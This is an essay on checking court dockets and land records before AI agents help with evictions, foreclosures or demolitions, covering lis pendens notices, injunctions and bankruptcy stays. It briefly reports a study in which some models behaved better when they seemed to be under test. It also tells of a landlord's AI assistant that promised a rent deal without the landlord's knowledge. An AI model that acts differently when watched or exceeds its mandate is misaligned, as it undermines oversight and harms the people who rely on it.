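# Court records as a check before AI helps enforce property claims

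## Why an AI might check court records before helping to enforce a property claim

A court-record check is a proposed safeguard for AI agents (AI systems that carry out computer tasks with little supervision). Before helping someone enforce a claim to land or buildings, the agent would search public records for signs that someone is contesting the claim in court, and would pause if it found any. Enforcement means any step that puts the claim into effect against someone, such as eviction, foreclosure sale (a lender's forced sale of a mortgaged property), repossession, clearance or demolition.

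Suppose a property manager asks an agent to prepare eviction papers for a house and book the lockout, when a sheriff or other officer removes the occupant and a locksmith changes the locks. The manager's employer holds a deed to the house, but the woman who lives there says she owns it. The manager does not mention a lawsuit, and the agent cannot tell from the request whether there is one. Most of the work is routine, such as filling in a form, paying a fee and scheduling the lockout, but if the woman is right, the agent will have helped evict her from a house she owns.

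### Title, possession and the two records

Title is legal ownership of a property, and possession is physical control of it. A tenant has possession while the landlord has title. In the lockout example, both sides claim title, and the occupant also has possession. In many American states, the court that hears evictions decides only who may possess the house, and disputes over title go to another court. The company can therefore hold a genuine eviction judgment while a lawsuit over its deed is still open in the other court.

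Each court keeps a docket, a running list of the filings, hearings and orders in a case. The land record is a separate public record of interests in land, such as deeds and mortgages. In some places the land office only stores the deeds that people bring to it, and a stored deed may be forged or void. In others the register determines who has title.

Filing a document means giving it to a court clerk, who enters it on the docket under a case number and the parties' names. Recording a document means submitting it to the land office, which indexes it by name or parcel. Neither happens automatically when the other does. If the occupant has sued to cancel the company's deed but has recorded nothing, the docket will show the lawsuit, but the land record will show no challenge to the deed. A notice of a lawsuit can also stay in the land record after the lawsuit has ended.

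A signal is an entry in the land or court record that an AI could treat as a reason to pause. The main candidates are a lis pendens, which is a notice in the land record that a lawsuit affects the property; a caveat, which warns of a claim and in many systems blocks new dealings with the land; a stay, which suspends proceedings or enforcement; and an injunction, which is a court order to do or not do something. A docket entry that shows only that a case is open is a weaker candidate.

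### Law-following AI

The check fits inside a larger proposal. In *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article in the *Fordham Law Review*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. The article concerns agents that can do anything an expert human can do at a computer, which did not yet exist when it was written. Such an agent could be loyal to its principal, the person it works for, but act only within the law, or it could be an "AI henchman" that obeys the law only when breaking it would harm the principal too much. Given the lockout request, a henchman would weigh how likely the occupant is to find a lawyer.

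O'Keefe and colleagues base part of their case on agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. A human agent has a duty to obey only lawful instructions. According to a legal encyclopedia they quote, the agent need not follow any instruction that "may subject the agent to criminal, civil, or administrative sanctions". An agent who commits an unlawful act on orders is also personally liable for it. Both rules would apply to a paralegal who received the manager's request, but not to an AI agent, because the law currently imposes duties only on persons. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose making AI agents "legal actors" that bear duties but need not hold any rights.

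Following the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, O'Keefe and colleagues point out that whoever builds a digital system can make unwanted behaviour difficult or impossible in advance, as a speed bump does on a road, instead of waiting to punish it. The law already does something similar with corporations. States grant charters only for lawful purposes, and directors who deliberately cause the company to break the law breach their own duties to it. Current AI models can read statutes and judgments in ordinary language, so designing an agent to follow the law does not mean writing a fixed list of rules in computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to find the applicable law, track changes in it and consult lawyers in hard cases.

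O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan allow that an AI agent need not obey every law and might sometimes take an action it believes may be illegal. They think the case for law-following agents is strongest where agents exercise government power. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), their shorter version for the legal publication Lawfare, takes no strong position on private users, whom police and civil suits can restrain after the fact.

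O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would insist that an agent scheduling lockouts for the sheriff's office follow the law, because it helps exercise the state's coercive power. They leave open whether the manager's agent, working on the same house that morning, must do so too. But remedies after the fact give little protection to someone in the occupant's position. An owner who wins her case a year later can receive damages, but by then the company may have sold the house to a stranger.

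O'Keefe and colleagues note that leading companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. But Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law* that legal compliance is not among the "hard constraints", or absolute prohibitions, in the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 to guide the behaviour of its Claude models.

### When lawfulness is the question before the court

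A law-following agent has to work out whether the lockout is lawful. Removing an occupant who has no right to the house is lawful under a valid judgment, but removing the owner based on a void deed may not be. The agent therefore needs to know whether the deed is valid, and if the occupant has sued to cancel it, a judge has yet to decide that question. More legal research may not settle it, because the doubt may concern a fact, such as whether the signature on the deed is hers.

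O'Keefe and colleagues list legal uncertainty among their open problems and consider two ways for an agent to handle it. The agent could reason from the legal materials to its own view, but they worry that it would sometimes reach wildly unorthodox conclusions and act on them. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which ties the agent to an institution with authority to decide. The prediction would need limits, since an agent must not count a bribed judge or hidden evidence in its user's favour. Their model is the American federal judge who has to predict how a state's highest court would decide a point of state law, and who may not base that prediction on a rumour that one of the justices takes bribes.

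Predicting how a court would rule makes good sense when no case exists, but less sense when a case is open, because there is little reason to act on a guess when the court is already due to rule. Suppose the agent gives the company an 85 percent chance of winning and books the lockout because it considers some legal risk acceptable. If the prediction is right, the company gains a few weeks or months. If it is wrong, the occupant bears the loss without ever having agreed to the risk.

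A serious difficulty with the check is that an open lawsuit does not generally forbid enforcement. Unless a statute or a judge has suspended the eviction, the company may be entitled to go ahead tomorrow, and an agent that only followed the law would book the lockout. The check is therefore a precaution beyond what the law requires, and its defenders have to justify it by the harm it prevents. The agency rule leaves some room for the check, since it releases an agent from instructions that *may* bring sanctions, but it does not require the agent to stop.

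Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars at the University of Cambridge in August 2025, without claiming a consensus. Much of the material is relevant to contested property. According to the summary, one advantage of law over moral principle as a guide for AI is that law has established procedures for settling disagreements about what it means. An agent that pauses while a property dispute is in court uses this advantage directly, by waiting for the procedure to finish. Participants also discussed "algorithmic resignation", in which an organisation withdraws AI assistance and leaves a decision to people, for instance when the system is too uncertain. Pausing because of a docket entry would be a narrow and fairly mechanical case of this.

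The same discussions also give reasons for doubt. An agent that consulted a lawyer over every legal question would be much less useful. A record search costs less than a lawyer, but someone still has to understand the results. Tests of legal AI depend on the jurisdiction, so a good score on one state's law is weak evidence of how a system will do on another's, and property law is among the most local areas of law. The participants also asked whether a law-following agent should read rules by their text or by their purpose. For example, if a judge has forbidden the company to sell the house, the text of the order doesn't mention changing the locks, but an agent that considered the order's purpose might conclude that the judge wanted everything left as it was.

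*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) makes the same point more forcefully. An agent trained on the letter of the law may find a shortcut that satisfies the wording but defeats the purpose. An agent trained on the spirit of the law needs moral and social judgement, which brings back the contested values that law was supposed to replace. The check described here could fail in the first way, because an agent that searched one county's docket under a misspelt name, found nothing and booked the lockout would have complied.

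She also discusses an experiment by researchers at the Luxembourg Tech School, who gave eight language models 322 prompts asking for help with violations of the laws of war. Most of the models refused more than 90 percent of the time, and the best refused more than 98 percent. She finds the result encouraging but fragile, because the prompts openly asked for help with obvious wrongs. The models are also several generations old. The result has almost no bearing on the lockout, because nothing in the manager's request looks wrong and most requests like it are lawful. If this one is unlawful, it is because of a fact outside the conversation, which the agent has to look for.

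Another of her objections supports checking court records. She cites a study in which five of 25 models behaved better when they appeared to be under test than when they appeared to be in use. This makes it hard to verify that a model is generally disposed to follow the law. A search is easier to audit because it leaves a record of the query, source, time and result, and an outsider can run it again.

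### The rule and its parts

The candidate rule is:

> Before act A on parcel P against person O, search sources S, and pause if a signal of class C appears.

In the example, P is the house and O is the woman living in it. Both are harder to identify than they seem, because land offices often list a parcel under a number that the manager never uses, and the occupant may have sued under a former name or through a family trust. S is the list of records the agent searches, which includes at least the land record and the dockets of the eviction court and whichever court hears title disputes.

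The check is most useful before steps that change who holds the property or whether the building still stands. The manager asked for papers and a lockout. If the papers open an eviction case, they bring the dispute before a judge, and the occupant can answer them there. Pausing before that filing could work against everyone by keeping the dispute out of the court that might settle it. The lockout, however, would end the occupant's possession, so checking first could protect her.

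C, the class of court records that would make the agent pause, also needs to be defined carefully. When the company evicts an occupant through a court, its own suit is an open case about the house. If C included every open case that names the occupant, the agent would pause at every lawful eviction because of its own user's filing. A workable class would have to pick out cases or orders that put the company's right in question, so the agent would need to read the docket entries as well as count them.

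An agent that pauses withholds help until someone answers a stated question. Suppose it finds the suit to cancel the deed. It gives the manager the case number and asks whether the court has ruled, or whether a judge has allowed the eviction to proceed in the meantime. If the manager sends a copy of the order, the agent books the lockout. If the agent refused instead, it would decline the job for good, whatever the manager produced. Refusal would be the wrong response to most signals, because the company may own the house and the suit may be hopeless.

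An agent could also warn the manager about the suit and carry on with the booking. That respects the user's authority and causes no delay, but it leaves the choice with the person who gains most from ignoring the warning. The rule does not require the agent to decide who owns the land, and the agent can pause without an opinion on whether the occupant will win. If it started to compare the deeds and estimate her chances, it would return to predicting how the judge will rule.

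Speed is the strongest reason to prefer a pause to a warning. Kolt worries that once AI agents enforce the law at superhuman speed, people who want to challenge a rule may be penalized before they can do so in court. He is writing about systems far more capable than a property manager's assistant, but the assistant could also act before a court hears the case. If it can prepare and book a lockout in minutes and the occupant's hearing is three weeks away, she no longer has the time that slow office work used to give her.

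But developers also have to consider how often the rule would stop people who are in the right. Lawfare's proceedings describe how developers already try to avoid both refusing harmless requests and helping with harmful ones, and suggest that how they balance these errors will affect whether users accept legal limits on AI as reasonable. Kolt observes that agents built on the same underlying models may act alike and make the same mistakes. A clerk who misreads a docket delays or allows one eviction, whereas a fault in a widely used agent would recur in every county where managers use it.

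### AI in evictions and foreclosures now

Landlords already use AI for several of the steps that lead to a lockout. In *The AI Arms Race Is Coming for Tenants*, tenant advocate Nori names four products that companies sell to landlords for eviction work: Possession Partner, EasyEviction, SueYa and EvictionAssistant. He says the sellers promise faster processing, fewer errors and less human involvement. Nori is campaigning for legal aid groups to adopt their own AI tools in response, so his warning about what is coming may be exaggerated, but the products give a fair idea of what landlords want.

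WHYY's *Philly tenants are fighting to limit AI in property management* reports that a company operating 25 apartment buildings in Philadelphia uses customised AI software to send reminders to renters who are behind on their payments. Its staff take over most of the tasks the software starts. Housing advocates there want to bar managers from using AI to add up arrears, citing anecdotes about tenants who were falsely accused of delinquency or late fees.

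*Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) relays a local television report about a North Carolina tenant who owed $4,000 in rent. An email from the leasing office told her that she could pay on November 30. The landlord's AI assistant had written it, without the landlord's knowledge according to the landlord, who evicted her anyway. She has since gone to court to reverse the eviction. On this account, her challenge reached a court only after she had lost her home, so an earlier search of court records would not have found it. The useful record was the email in the landlord's own outbox, and a state senator quoted in the article said the landlord should have looked there first.

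No developer appears to have announced that its system checks dockets or land records before helping a landlord or lender. Such a check may exist, since sellers publish little about how their products work internally. This conclusion is even less certain for systems that detect encroachment on land from aerial images, which belong to a separate industry.

The closest example of such a check is fictional and helps a tenant. Stanford Law School describes an imagined legal aid office in rural Minnesota whose AI intake system interviews a tenant by text message, asks for the eviction notice, pulls the public record from the court's online portal and looks for a pattern in the landlord's filings. A landlord's AI agent would need much the same access to search for a lawsuit against its user. In a real project, Stanford University (2026) reports that its researchers and the Los Angeles Superior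 Court have analysed about 150,000 eviction filings to learn why litigants struggle, and will next test tools inside the court.

People who resist enforcement also use AI, which directly affects how C should be chosen. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) reports that attorneys are seeing a wave of suits, filed by people without lawyers, against mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments and handle foreclosures. The suits contain invented citations and long-discredited arguments. These attorneys work in the mortgage business and have an obvious interest in describing the suits this way, and a badly written suit can still contain a good claim. But a chatbot can now draft a complaint in an evening. If any open suit against the lender counted as a signal, a borrower could halt every agent that follows the rule just by paying a filing fee.

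## Notices of pending litigation and who files them

Someone who sues over land can put the suit on the land record by recording a lis pendens (Latin for "suit pending"). In *Kirkeby v. Sup. Ct* (2004), the Supreme Court of California defined it as a recorded document that gives constructive notice of a lawsuit over title to a property or the right to possess it. Constructive notice means the law treats people as knowing about the suit whether or not they looked. Each notice describes a particular property, and only suits over land qualify, so a notice looks like a better signal than an open case on the docket, though how much better depends on who filed it.

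### From common-law rule to recorded notice

The rule behind these notices is older than the notices themselves. In *Bellamy v Sabine*, an English case of 1857, Lord Chancellor Cranworth said that while a suit is pending, neither side can transfer the disputed property so as to affect the opponent. Lord Justice Turner reasoned that if such transfers could defeat a claim, no suit over land could succeed, because a losing defendant could sell the land. In his view, the rule applied whether or not the buyer knew of the suit.

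In *Faiyaz Husain Khan vs Munshi Prag Narain* (1907), the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for India, quoted both judges. A lender had sued on his mortgage on 13 July 1891. Two days later, before anyone had served a summons, the owner mortgaged the same land to a second lender. The second lender won a separate order for sale, and the owner's son bought the land and took possession. The first lender's son then bought the same land at the sale in his father's suit and tried to remove the owner's son. The Privy Council ruled for the first lender's son because, under section 52 of India's Transfer of Property Act of 1882, a mortgage made during the suit could not affect the rights that the first lender won in it. The decision depended on the date of the suit and mentions no entry in any register, so a search of the land record alone might not have revealed the suit.

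That rule is hard on a buyer who had no way to learn of the suit, and legislatures softened it by requiring suits to be publicly recorded, some of them before *Bellamy*. Under the *Judgment Mortgage (Ireland) Act 1850*, a suit bound a buyer without express notice of it only if someone had registered it within the five years before the purchase.

*Cal. Code of Civil Procedure § 405.20*, as published by Casemine, lets a party who asserts a "real property claim" record a notice of the pending suit with the county recorder. The notice must name all the parties and describe the property. New York's *Notice of Pendency; Constructive Notice* (Justia, 2022) covers suits whose judgment would affect title to land or its possession, use or enjoyment. The claimant files the notice with the county clerk and attaches the complaint unless it is already on file there, according to the New York State Senate's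 *Filing, content and indexing of notice of pendency*.

### What a notice does, and what it leaves alone

Suppose the woman in the lockout example sues to cancel the company's deed and then records a notice that names both sides and describes the house. Anyone who later buys the house from the company, or lends against it, is bound by the outcome of the lawsuit. If the company sells to a stranger in June and she wins in December, the stranger can lose the house without ever having taken part in the case. If she had not recorded the notice, a buyer who did not know about the suit could probably have kept the house. She does not need the notice against the company, which already knows that she has sued.

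The company may still sell the property. In *Arrow Sand & Gravel, Inc. v. Superior Court* (1985), the Supreme Court of California held that, as a legal matter, a recorded notice "is not an impediment to the sale of real property." The company may also still evict, because the notice is a warning to buyers and lenders, and a lockout doesn't transfer any interest in the property to them.

A notice can even help someone evict. Underwood Law's *What is the Legal Effect of a Lis Pendens* describes *Goldstein v. Ray*, a 1981 California appeal. The owner of a building agreed to sell it, and the buyers sued to enforce the agreement and recorded a notice. The owner then leased the building to tenants for five years. The buyers won the suit and were entitled to evict the tenants, because the lease was void and the notice had warned the tenants before they signed. An agent asked to help with that eviction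 would have found a lis pendens on the building, but the notice was part of the reason the eviction was lawful.

The notice protects the woman well against a sale, because a court can take title back from a later buyer. It protects her least against a lockout or a demolition, because no judgment can give her back a year out of her home or a house that the company has knocked down. A pause by the agent would add the most protection in those cases.

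### Certificates, caveats and liens

Canadian courts use a certificate of pending litigation. The LTSA, British Columbia's land title authority, explains in its manual that a certificate gives notice that the person suing claims an interest in land, but does not create one. In *Wolastoqey Nations v. New Brunswick and Canada, et.al* (2024), however, Justice Gregory of the Court of King's Bench of New Brunswick wrote that although a certificate in theory gives notice, "in practice it is injunctive and can be punitive in effect". She quoted an earlier decision that in practice a certificate keeps the owner from dealing with the land until the suit ends.

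Her remark did not decide the case, since she had already held that the province's land registers could not accept certificates based on Aboriginal title, but it does describe a real effect. Few people want to buy a house that is the subject of a lawsuit, and a lender may have its own rules about certificates. In *Biggar v. Tran* (2024), which the LTSA summarises, investors in three hotels registered certificates against the hotel companies' properties, and the registrations alone put the companies in breach of their loan agreements. The court cancelled the certificates because the investors had bought shares and not land. These effects concern sales and loans, and they do not support the idea that a certificate works as an injunction against an eviction.

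A caveat is stronger in one respect, because it can block new dealings with the land. It can be lodged without suing anybody, for example by a bank to protect a loan or a buyer to protect a contract. In Australia, a caveat can lapse if the person who lodged it receives a formal lapsing notice and does not get an extension from a court. An agent that finds a caveat therefore learns that a transfer may not go through, but there may be no court case behind it. A caveat does not stop a lockout, because a lockout needs no entry in the register.

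A lien is a creditor's right to have a debt paid out of the property, so the holder already has an interest in the land. Someone who files a notice of pending litigation (lis pendens) only claims to have an interest. Law Journal Newsletters (2011) reports a New York appeal in which a buyer had signed a contract for a property but had not recorded the contract. When the seller contracted with someone else, the first buyer sued and filed a notice. The court held that the notice did not create an interest superior to that of a later good-faith buyer who records first.

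An ordinary creditor cannot use a notice of pending litigation as a makeshift lien. The LTSA describes *Wang v. Cai* (2022), where a woman said she had paid ¥5.04 million in exchange for C$1 million but received only C$100,000. She registered a certificate of pending litigation against a property the defendant owned. The court cancelled it because nothing she alleged gave her a claim to the property itself. For an AI agent, a lien mostly shows that someone is owed money, which is common and often undisputed.

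### Whose notice is it?

When a foreclosure goes through a court, the lender brings the suit and files a notice of pending litigation, or lis pendens, to bind anyone who buys from the borrower while the case is open. New York requires the notice to include the mortgage servicer's name and telephone number when the property is a one- to four-family home. An AI agent working for the lender that paused at any lis pendens would stop at its own user's filing, as it would with an eviction suit on the docket. Perversely, this rule would also delay lenders who had gone to a judge but not those who had foreclosed without a court case and so left no notice.

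A lender may have a notice of pending litigation on record when the borrower has none. In *Arrow Sand*, a lender sued to foreclose on a company's land. The company answered the complaint but filed no cross-complaint. After it lost, it recorded a notice that it would appeal, and the trial court struck the notice. California then allowed only plaintiffs, and defendants who had filed cross-complaints, to record such notices. The lender bought the land at the foreclosure sale, and the Supreme Court of California upheld the restriction.

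The wording has since changed, but the person recording a notice must still assert a real property claim. The statute, as quoted in *Kirkeby*, defines such a claim as a cause of action in a pleading. An owner who only defends has no cause of action, so she probably still cannot record a notice. The land record would then look the same whether she was fighting the foreclosure or had never replied, and the agent could find out only by checking the docket.

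In New York, an eviction case usually takes the form of a summary proceeding to recover possession, which cannot support a notice of pending litigation. A tenant who wants to file a notice has to bring a separate lawsuit of a different kind. In *Lawlor v 543 Second Ave. LLC* (2008), a tenant sued to be restored to her rent-controlled apartment, and a New York appeals court refused to cancel her notice. A notice like hers is close to what the check is meant to find, because the person who claims the home filed it against the people who control it.

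According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Practice Law & Rules Section 6501*, the office of the attorney general may also file a notice when criminal charges affect a property's title or possession, and the notice lasts until the prosecution ends. If the woman in the example says the company's deed is forged, a prosecutor's notice would be strong evidence that someone with no stake in the house takes the allegation seriously.

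Other notices have little to do with the people in the building. In *Kirkeby*, Cynthia Kirkeby accused her brother and his wife of looting a company that made identification tags for pets, and brought 27 claims for a total of $4.9 million. One claim was that the couple had moved two properties, their home and a rental, into a family partnership to keep them from creditors. She recorded notices on both properties, and the court held that she was entitled to because she was seeking to undo the transfers. If a tenant of the rental had stopped paying rent, an agent preparing the eviction would have found a valid notice that had no bearing on whether the tenant could stay.

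The notice may also cover more land than the dispute does. The LTSA cites a case in which buyers had paid for one lot in a subdivision that was not yet registered. They could register their certificate only against the whole parcel, so the court let it cover all the proposed lots. An agent working on another lot would find a certificate from people who had no interest in that lot.

The agent should count a notice only if the underlying suit disputes the user's right to take the requested action against the occupant in question. Notices name the parties, so an agent can often start by matching names. But a lender may sue through a trustee whose name the user never mentions, and an agent that missed the connection would mistake the user's own notice for an opponent's. The complaint is more reliable than the names alone, and in New York the agent should be able to find it in the same office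 as the notice.

### Filing without a judge

A claimant does not need a judge's approval to file a notice of pending litigation in New York. In *5303 Realty Corp. v. O & Y Equity Corp.* (1984), the New York Court of Appeals called the notice "a potent shield" for people who claim an interest in land. The court also said that notices should be confined to suits that directly affect the land because they are so powerful and so easy to obtain. According to a later decision published by New York Courts, the plaintiff does not have to show that the case has any merit.

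A judge asked to cancel a notice of pending litigation may review it only narrowly. In *Toporovsky v Toporovsky* (2026), a woman who said she owned 30 percent of a company sued the relatives who ran it. They had contracted to sell the company's Bronx properties for $8.5 million, and she alleged that appraisers had valued them at $10 million to $14 million. Among other things, she sought an order barring the sale. The defendants asked the trial judge to cancel her notice, arguing that she owned part of the company but none of the land. He explained that a court deciding such a request reads only the complaint and does not consider whether the suit is likely to succeed. He left the notice in place, although she had not opposed the motion.

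A notice affects the owner before any judge has reviewed the claim. *Kirkeby* quotes an earlier California decision that a notice makes a property unmarketable and useless as security for a loan. The owner may then settle just to remove the notice, regardless of the suit's merits. "The potential for abuse is obvious," the earlier court wrote. An AI that paused on every opposing notice would add to that pressure, because someone with a weak claim could delay an eviction as well as a sale. A borrower with a chatbot-drafted complaint would only have to record one more document to do so.

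In *AB Stable VIII LLC v Law Off. of Ning Ye, Esq* (2022), a law office and a second defendant had filed notices on a Manhattan hotel, the Essex House, and on the Corning Glass Building. They relied on a lawsuit in Washington, D.C., which could not support a notice in New York. Two of the three companies that complained had never been parties to that lawsuit, and the Washington court had dismissed the third from the case. The judge found that the defendants had filed in bad faith, cancelled both notices and barred the defendants from filing more. The companies then found another notice, on the Waldorf Astoria, that they had missed before the hearing. The judge cancelled that one too and imposed a $7,500 sanction.

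An agent could have caught some of this, because the Waldorf notice carried the caption of an out-of-state case and the Washington docket would have shown who was still a party. But an agent that checked only whether a notice existed would have paused, and a $7,500 sanction is a small penalty for tying up a property as valuable as the Waldorf Astoria.

### Removing a bad notice

California gives owners a fairly strong remedy. Anyone with an interest in the property can ask the court to expunge the notice, which removes its legal effect, and Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 405.30* puts the burden of proof on the claimant. The court must expunge the notice if the complaint contains no real property claim or if the claimant cannot show that the claim is probably valid. Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 405.32* still contained the probable validity test in April 2025.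 Justia's *2009 California Code of Civil Procedure* (2009) defines probable validity as being more likely than not to win.

Even when a claim passes this test, the court can expunge the notice if money would protect the claimant well enough. The owner then gives an undertaking, a bond that covers the claimant's losses. Under the rules in Justia's *Code of Civil Procedure Section 405.30-405.39* (2010), if the claimant intends to live in a single-family house, the court still applies the usual presumption that no other property can replace it. This makes a bond harder to accept, which would help the woman in the example. The court can also require the claimant to post a bond to keep the notice. The losing side normally pays the winner's legal fees for the motion unless it had substantial justification. A claimant whose notice the court has expunged needs permission to record another.

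New York's remedies are narrower. As *Toporovsky* sets out, a court must cancel the notice if the claimant fails to serve the summons in time or the parties settle, and it may cancel if the claimant has not sued or pursued the case in good faith. It can then make the claimant pay the resulting costs. But the owner cannot recover costs under that provision when the court cancels the notice because the suit was never about land, which is one of the most common complaints. An owner can offer a bond in place of the notice, except in foreclosure, partition (a suit to divide co-owned property) and dower (a surviving spouse's claim). The foreclosure exception protects lenders by preventing borrowers from replacing the notice with a bond.

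A New York notice also expires after three years unless the court extends it first, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Practice Law & Rules Section 6513*. In the New York Courts decision, the plaintiff waited until the last moment to ask for more time and missed the deadline. A suit can continue after its notice expires, so an agent that ignored expired notices without checking the docket could miss an active dispute.

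In *Zhong* (2022), another case from the LTSA's manual, a British Columbia court declined to cancel a certificate outright but required $400,000 in security to remove it before a sale closed. The court based the amount partly on the claimant's chances of winning. Faegre Drinker's *Four Things to Know About Lis Pendens* (2015) warns that a careless notice can lead to liability for slander of title, a false statement that damages someone's ownership. It also describes a New York lawyer who filed a notice in a Wisconsin federal case over a claim unrelated to the land. The court sanctioned him and his client.

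These remedies limit a claimant's power to block a sale cheaply by filing a notice, but they don't remove it. They work only after the owner has found the notice, hired a lawyer and waited for a hearing. In California, an order to expunge has no effect until the time for seeking review runs out, normally 20 days after a party serves written notice of the order. A ruling that leaves the notice in place does give an agent better evidence than the notice alone. When a Californian notice survives a challenge to the claim's probable validity, a judge has looked at the evidence and found that the claimant is more likely than not to win. Surviving a challenge like the one in *Toporovsky*, in New York, shows only that the complaint concerns land in the right way. An agent should give the Californian ruling far more weight, and it has to read the order on the docket to know which question the judge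 answered.

### What a notice implies for four requests

In the table, the user is the person asking the agent for help, and the agent has confirmed that the notice and the lawsuit are both active.

| Request | The user's side filed the notice | The opposing side filed the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | In a foreclosure, this is the lender's own suit. The agent should look for the judgment that orders the sale and should not pause because of the notice. | The user may sell, but the buyer takes the risk of the suit. The agent should pause until the user confirms that the buyer knows about it. |
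| Loan secured on the property | The user is still suing for the property, or for rights in it, that the loan would depend on. The agent should make sure that the lender knows. | The lender could lose its security if the opponent wins. The agent should pause until the user confirms that the lender knows. |
| Eviction | The notice may help the user against people who moved in after it. It does not replace a judgment for possession, which the agent should ask to see. | If the occupant filed it to claim the home, the agent should pause and ask whether a judge has let the eviction proceed. If the suit does not concern the occupant's right to stay, the notice is no reason to pause. |
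| Demolition | If the user is suing for title, the court has yet to decide who owns the building. The agent should pause until the user produces a judgment or an order that allows the work. | The notice does not forbid the work, but winning the suit would not bring the building back. The agent should pause if the opponent claims the building or a right to use it. |

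## What stays and injunctions forbid, whom they bind and when they end

A notice of pending litigation leaves the company in the lockout example free to evict, but a stay or an injunction can make the same eviction unlawful. An agent that follows the law would then have to stop, even if its developer had not added a court-record check. The difficulty is telling what the order forbids and whether it is still in force. An order that halts a sale may not forbid the lockout, and one that protected the occupant last year may have ended since.

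The US Supreme Court explained in *Nken v. Holder* (2009) that an injunction is directed at a person, whereas a stay acts on the court case, by halting proceedings or suspending the force of an order. Suppose the company already has a judgment for possession. If an appeal court stays that judgment, the sheriff has no authority to remove the woman until the stay ends. If the judge in her title suit instead forbids the company to evict her, the judgment remains valid, but enforcing it would violate the injunction. The agent would find the stay on the docket of the eviction case or the appeal, but the injunction might appear only on the docket of the title suit.

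### The automatic stay in bankruptcy

In the United States, filing a bankruptcy petition starts a stay automatically, without a decision by a judge. Tarrant County's *Bankruptcy Automatic Stays Research Guide* quotes a legal dictionary that calls this stay a bar to "all judicial and extrajudicial collection efforts", which means that, with some exceptions, creditors may not try to collect from the debtor in or out of court. The stay gives the court time to work out creditors' rights before any creditor can seize property.

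Section 362 of the Bankruptcy Code, in govinfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, imposes a stay when someone files for bankruptcy. The stay applies to "all entities", including people who don't know about the case. It halts lawsuits over the debtor's earlier debts and the enforcement of earlier judgments. It also forbids anyone to take possession of property in the bankruptcy estate (the property covered by the case) or to enforce a lien against it. If a lender has scheduled a foreclosure sale for Friday and the borrower files on Thursday, the sale normally has to stop, even if the borrower has no defence to the foreclosure. An individual injured by a wilful violation can recover damages and legal fees, and sometimes punitive damages.

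A bankruptcy petition has a date and takes legal effect at once, so it could be a useful signal for an AI agent, but the agent has to search the federal bankruptcy court's docket as well as those of the eviction court and the court hearing the title suit. It also has to check who filed. If the company goes bankrupt, the stay halts the woman's suit to cancel the deed, because that is a proceeding against the debtor, but it doesn't protect her from an eviction the company is pursuing. An agent that paused for any bankruptcy would therefore get the right result for the wrong reason. Treating the stay as the end of her challenge would be a worse mistake, because the stay only halts her suit.

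### Petitions that do not stop an eviction or a sale

Congress made an exception to the stay for landlords who won a judgment for possession of the tenant's home before the tenant filed for bankruptcy. These evictions can generally continue. The tenant can delay the eviction for 30 days by depositing the rent that will fall due in that time and certifying, under penalty of perjury, that the law still allows a tenant to pay off the whole default after judgment. A tenant who pays off the default within the 30 days, and certifies this too, keeps the protection of the stay. If the landlord objects to either certificate, the court must hold a hearing within ten days.

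An agent that finds a tenant's petition therefore has to look for the certificate and the deposit. If the tenant disclosed the judgment but filed no certificate, the exception applies immediately, and the clerk must send both sides a certified copy of the docket showing that the certificate is missing. Its absence has a definite legal effect and the clerk has confirmed it, whereas a missing entry is usually weak evidence because the searcher may have looked in the wrong place.

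The exception covers only a landlord's judgment against someone who lives in the property under a lease or rental agreement. The woman in the example says she owns the house. If she filed for bankruptcy the day before the lockout, the company's judgment would not fit the wording of the exception, although it might look just like a landlord's on the eviction docket.

Another exception lets a landlord go ahead with an eviction 15 days after certifying that the tenant has endangered the property or used illegal drugs there, unless the tenant objects. The stay also does not prevent governments from enforcing their police and regulatory powers, so a city that has condemned an unsafe building may be able to demolish it while the owner is bankrupt. The city could not use this exception to collect a money judgment.

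Some borrowers file one bankruptcy petition after another to hold off a foreclosure. If an individual had a bankruptcy case dismissed within the past year, the stay in the new case ends after 30 days "with respect to the debtor", unless a judge holds a hearing, finds that the new filing is in good faith and extends the stay. Because of the quoted wording, one can argue that the stay still covers property of the estate. If the debtor had two or more cases dismissed in the past year, the new petition brings no stay, though the court can impose one if someone asks within 30 days and proves that the filing is in good faith. The latest petition could look the same in all these situations, so the agent would have to find the debtor's earlier cases, perhaps under another spelling of the name, and see when and how they ended.

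A lender can also get an order that lifts the stay on a property even in later bankruptcies. The court must find that the petition was part of a scheme to delay, hinder or defraud creditors, and that the scheme involved either several bankruptcies affecting the property or a transfer of an interest in it without the lender's consent or the court's approval. Once the lender records the order, it applies for two years in any later bankruptcy that affects the property. If the borrower gave a cousin a share of the house and the cousin then filed, the cousin's petition would not stop the foreclosure unless the court granted relief from the order, for example because circumstances had changed. The order is one of the few entries in the land record that give an agent a reason not to pause. An agent that searched the record only for notices of pending litigation would miss the order and stop for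 a petition that had no effect on the sale.

Even an ordinary bankruptcy stay can end without a ruling. A creditor may ask the court to lift it, for example because the debtor has no equity in the property and doesn't need it to reorganise. If the request concerns property of the estate, the stay ends for that creditor after thirty days unless the court orders it to continue. So a docket that shows nothing for two months after a request may mean that the creditor is free to act. In other situations, such as the dismissal of the bankruptcy, the court must confirm on request that the stay has ended. An agent that has paused could ask the manager for that confirmation instead of interpreting section 362 itself.

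### An appeal without a stay

An appeal does not usually suspend the judgment, so the losing side has to ask for a stay and may not get one. Under *Nken*, a federal appeals court considers whether the applicant has made a strong showing that the appeal is likely to succeed, whether the applicant will suffer irreparable injury without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure others, and where the public interest lies. The first two factors matter most, and a mere possibility of success or injury is not enough.

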